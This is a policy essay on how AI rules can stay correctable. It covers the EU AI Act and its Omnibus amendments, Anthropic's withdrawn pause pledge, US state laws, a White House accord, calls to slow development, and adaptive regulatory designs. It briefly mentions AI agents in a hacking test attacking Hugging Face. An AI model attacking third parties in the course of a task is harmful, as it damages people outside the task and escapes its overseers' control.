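The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by what people used them for. It banned a few uses and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing whom to hire. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which can do many of these jobs. Lawmakers added rules for them during the negotiations.

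| Step | Date | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First bans apply | February 2025 | 46 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 52 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 64 |
| Bans on two more kinds of system apply | December 2026 | 68 |
| Duties for high-risk uses apply | December 2027 | 80 |
| Duties for AI in products such as medical devices apply | August 2028 | 88 |

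AI changed greatly in the first 64 months. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its January 2026 figures show this length doubling about every 196 days since 2019. At that rate, it doubles about ten times in 64 months, a thousandfold increase. The true increase is probably larger, because growth has sped up. METR put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and Claude Mythos Preview, tested three years later, at 16 hours or more. That alone is a 270-fold increase. METR mostly uses software tasks and considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, so we can't use these numbers to measure danger. But they show that lawmakers in 2021 could have known little about the models their law would cover.

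It now seems that lawmakers fixed the list of high-risk uses too early. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were general models in a hacking test, and no list of uses like hiring or credit scoring would have covered them. The Commission relies on rules that lawmakers added later to deal with such incidents. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents happened, whether they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. If the EU had passed the original proposal within a year, it would have had a law sooner, but without those rules. Paz (2025) argues more broadly in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that companies design products to stay outside fixed categories, and the harm moves elsewhere. That is plausible, but his white paper offers no data on how often it happens.

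The dates were much easier to change. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers postponed these duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every four months in recent years. If that continues, it will grow 16-fold between August 2026 and the first new date, and 64-fold by the second.

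The Omnibus also made the Act stricter by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, with fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Lawmakers postponed duties that had not yet begun and kept the earlier bans in force. Pierson's theory would predict this, since few people organise their work around a rule before it applies, but one law is weak evidence for a pattern.

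The AI Act's division of AI into classes of risk, proposed in 2021, has survived so far. Either it is now hard to replace or lawmakers still think it is right, and we can't tell which from the Act's history. Officials are also building on it. The Commission is consulting until January 2027 on a template for an assessment that some organisations using high-risk systems will have to complete from December 2027.

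A postponement can also have permanent effects. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though the rule is stricter for systems meant for public authorities. If companies launch 100 such systems a month, postponing the duties by 16 months exempts another 1,600. If companies then significantly redesign half of the remaining exempt systems each year, only 200 will still be exempt after three years. The exemption rewards companies for leaving old designs alone, but because software changes quickly, it should do less damage than the one the US Clean Air Act gave to existing power plants, some of which ran for decades without modern pollution controls.

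Enforcement has barely started. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. It asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the ones about how much computing power developers use.

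### A pledge that Anthropic could withdraw

Companies can make and repeal their own rules faster than the EU can. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it pledged to pause training if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge had lasted 29 months, less than half the time the EU took to get from proposal to enforcement.

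The pledge had few of the supports that Pierson describes. Anthropic could rewrite it without anyone's permission, no outsider could enforce it, and few people's jobs depended on it. Competition meanwhile made it harder to keep. In terms of the two-state game, Anthropic had promised to abstain even if its rivals adopted.

The new condition makes sense for one company acting alone, but it would achieve little if every company adopted it, because only the leader could ever be obliged to pause. The leader might seldom consider its lead significant, since the median leading model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks. Without the pledge, rivals and governments can't count on Anthropic to pause, though it still could, and it did postpone a training run in November 2026.

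The practice of publishing a safety framework lasted much better. Other leading developers published similar frameworks, and California and New York now require large developers to have one. The early company policies probably helped determine the form of regulation, but they did not determine how strict it is. A company can meet the requirement by describing how it manages catastrophic risks, without promising that it will ever pause.

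### State laws and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Those companies must publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and to an authority such as the police within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). These summaries are useful because dangerous behaviour may appear before a model goes on sale.

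Other states have similar laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives companies 15 days to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, also requires independent audits, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains. California and New York use the same computing and revenue thresholds. Sharing thresholds makes compliance cheaper, but it is also the kind of coordination Pierson describes. If 10²⁶ operations turns out to be the wrong number, several legislatures will have to correct it.

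New York's penalties are at most 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones. These are small for a company with revenue of 20 billion dollars, which could face an EU fine of 600 million, 200 times New York's maximum for a repeated violation. The legislature's original bill allowed penalties ten times as large, so the New York rule was eroding before it took effect. Repealing what remains would still take another vote of the legislature or a federal law that overrides it.

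On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page voluntary accord with President Trump. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and a committee of independent board members to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

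The accord has become more specific since then. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim to" meet by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If the companies keep to these dates, their auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards exist.

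On paper, the accord goes further than California's or New York's law because it includes an external auditor. But a company that finds the auditor inconvenient can leave the accord, whereas it can't escape New York's law without giving up its business there. The accord may still have some indirect legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. It has long treated breaking a published privacy policy as deception, and it might treat breaking a safety promise the same way. A company that withdraws its promise openly, as Anthropic did, would be much harder to accuse of deception.

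### The calls to slow down

Regulation specialists call the difficulty of keeping rules up to date with technology the "pacing problem". It was the starting point of a conference described in IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018). Governments can try to make rules more quickly or try to slow the technology. In 2026, a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and an essay by Amodei, "We Must Pace the Frontier", called for slowing the technology.

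In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wrote that AI self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". If he is right, this is a reason to act soon, because each month of delay would allow more progress than the last, and a company could gain more by breaking an agreement.

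A moderate slowdown could matter a great deal if safety work takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose engineers need 12 months to build a new set of safeguards, and each set becomes inadequate once AI can do tasks four times as long. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, each set is out of date after eight months, four months before its replacement is ready. If it doubles every eight months, each set lasts 16 months, and its replacement is ready four months early. On these invented numbers, developers could keep safeguards up to date without stopping, but they would need to slow down before deploying systems that depend on unfinished safeguards.

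Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety concerns. That delay is evidence that one company can slow down by itself, but much weaker evidence that all of them will. Anthropic's abandoned pledge suggests that they may not when the race is close. Trump has rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", but that statement is not an argument that safety work can keep up.

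The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warns that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors. Pierson's theory partly supports his warning, since whoever benefits from a rule will defend it. But whether the warning applies depends on the rule. New York's law exempts small competitors from its heaviest duties. An agreement among today's leading companies on how fast everyone may improve would be more worrying.

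MacAskill considers how an international slowdown might work in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He sees two large obstacles. When progress is fastest, a country could gain a lot by breaking an agreement before its rival found out, and governments would find it hard to enforce limits on software improvements. Limits on visible things such as new chips and power stations should be easier to check. He also thinks that leaders in both the United States and China would dislike an economy that doubled every six months, because they could lose their positions, and that neither country could speed up for long without the other noticing. OpenAI announced its restart of training three weeks late, which is a reason to be less confident that a rival would notice, although intelligence agencies may learn more than the public does.

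Politics can change faster than legislation can be passed. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys. The EU then renewed its push for a global agreement. Such an opportunity may last less time than the EU took to pass the AI Act, so negotiators may do better to agree quickly on something they can revise later.

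### Designing rules that people can correct

Several designs could make early decisions easier to correct. They address different causes of irreversibility, but none does much about competition between countries.

Staged release gives people less time to build their lives around a product before its faults appear. A developer offers a model to a few customers, then to more, and only then publishes its parameters, the one step that nobody can undo. American regulators similarly approve a drug after trials on a fairly small and healthy group of people, then watch for harm among everyone else. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes the traditional form of this monitoring as weak, because it relied on busy doctors to suspect that a treatment they had chosen was causing the problem and then take the trouble to report it. Releasing a model in stages also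 reveals few faults if nobody is looking for harm, and competitors can make the delay pointless. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, but before it released the largest version, two recent graduates published a similar model of the same size.

Governments can also commit in advance to act when a measurement crosses a threshold, so that they don't need to win a new political fight while companies and customers are becoming dependent on the technology. But they may choose the wrong measurement. American air-pollution rules at first limited the total amount of particles in the air, mostly out of concern about visible smoke. Studies later linked the worst health effects to smaller particles, and regulators changed the limit to cover particles below 10 micrometres and then below 2.5. Computing power may be a similarly poor measure for AI. If better methods halved the computing needed for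 a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in three years by one that takes about 1.3 × 10²⁵, which New York's law would not cover. Thresholds that a company sets for itself have another weakness, which is that the company can change them.

Regulators changed the particle limits because Congress had required them to keep reviewing the evidence. McCray and colleagues call this planned adaptation. A programme qualifies only if the government commits in advance to re-examine a rule and works to gather new facts for the review. This makes an institution less rigid and gives researchers a reason to study a question that would otherwise seem closed. McCray and colleagues examined 32 American initiatives and found that only five qualified. Six of the rest were promises to review rules every few years, and McCray's team could not confirm that anyone had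 kept them. The highway safety agency had studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule it had changed because of the results.

Even the air-pollution programme, the best of the five, often missed its five-year deadline, and several reviews began only after lawsuits. But it did change limits, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. Outsiders such as Congress usually had to impose these programmes, because agencies worry about the cost of reopening old rules and about looking indecisive. Companies may also prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that keeps changing.

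A five-year review cycle would be far too slow for AI. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. New York requires companies to review their frameworks annually, but a company that reviews its own policy lacks the separation between policymaker and reviewer that McCray and colleagues found. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, could help by evaluating AI systems independently and working with the state to review the frameworks.

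Accidents can also trigger reviews, instead of a fixed schedule. America's National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and looks for patterns in near misses. Congress made it independent of the transport department after cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft. It has issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out over 80 percent of them. A company that can refuse an investigation will be most tempted to do so when the findings would be worst, so an AI equivalent would need a legal right to examine company records.

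Keeping people able to do a job without AI counters the loss of skills. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars, then resumed about a decade later, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. It could resume because the textbooks and some of the teachers were still there. A fallback that nobody has used for years is hard to keep funding, because an office that cuts the staff who can work without the software looks more efficient until the software fails or someone tests the office without it.

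Expiry dates weaken the advantage that existing rules have over new ones. In the US Senate, where most laws need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, 41 senators can usually protect an old law from repeal. If the law has an expiry date, 41 senators can instead end it by blocking its renewal. Expiry dates remove good rules as easily as bad ones. The federal ban on many semi-automatic rifles expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Renewal can also become routine, as it did for many years with the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act.

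Expiry dates may therefore suit exemptions better than protections. Under the Omnibus, generative AI systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial, and that exemption ended on schedule, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). The exemption for existing high-risk systems could have had an expiry date too.

MacAskill wants any major new law or institution to be explicitly temporary, because AGI could make a commitment last indefinitely. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every law should expire after 19 years, since the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill suggests that the limit might be 20 years, or a set amount of computation, which would be reached sooner if AI sped up the pace of change. His best example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications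 satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Intelsat's members could renegotiate because no member's survival depended on the project. Members of an international project to build AGI might not be able to. If the project's directors controlled the most powerful AI in the world when the interim agreement ran out, the other members could not make them leave.
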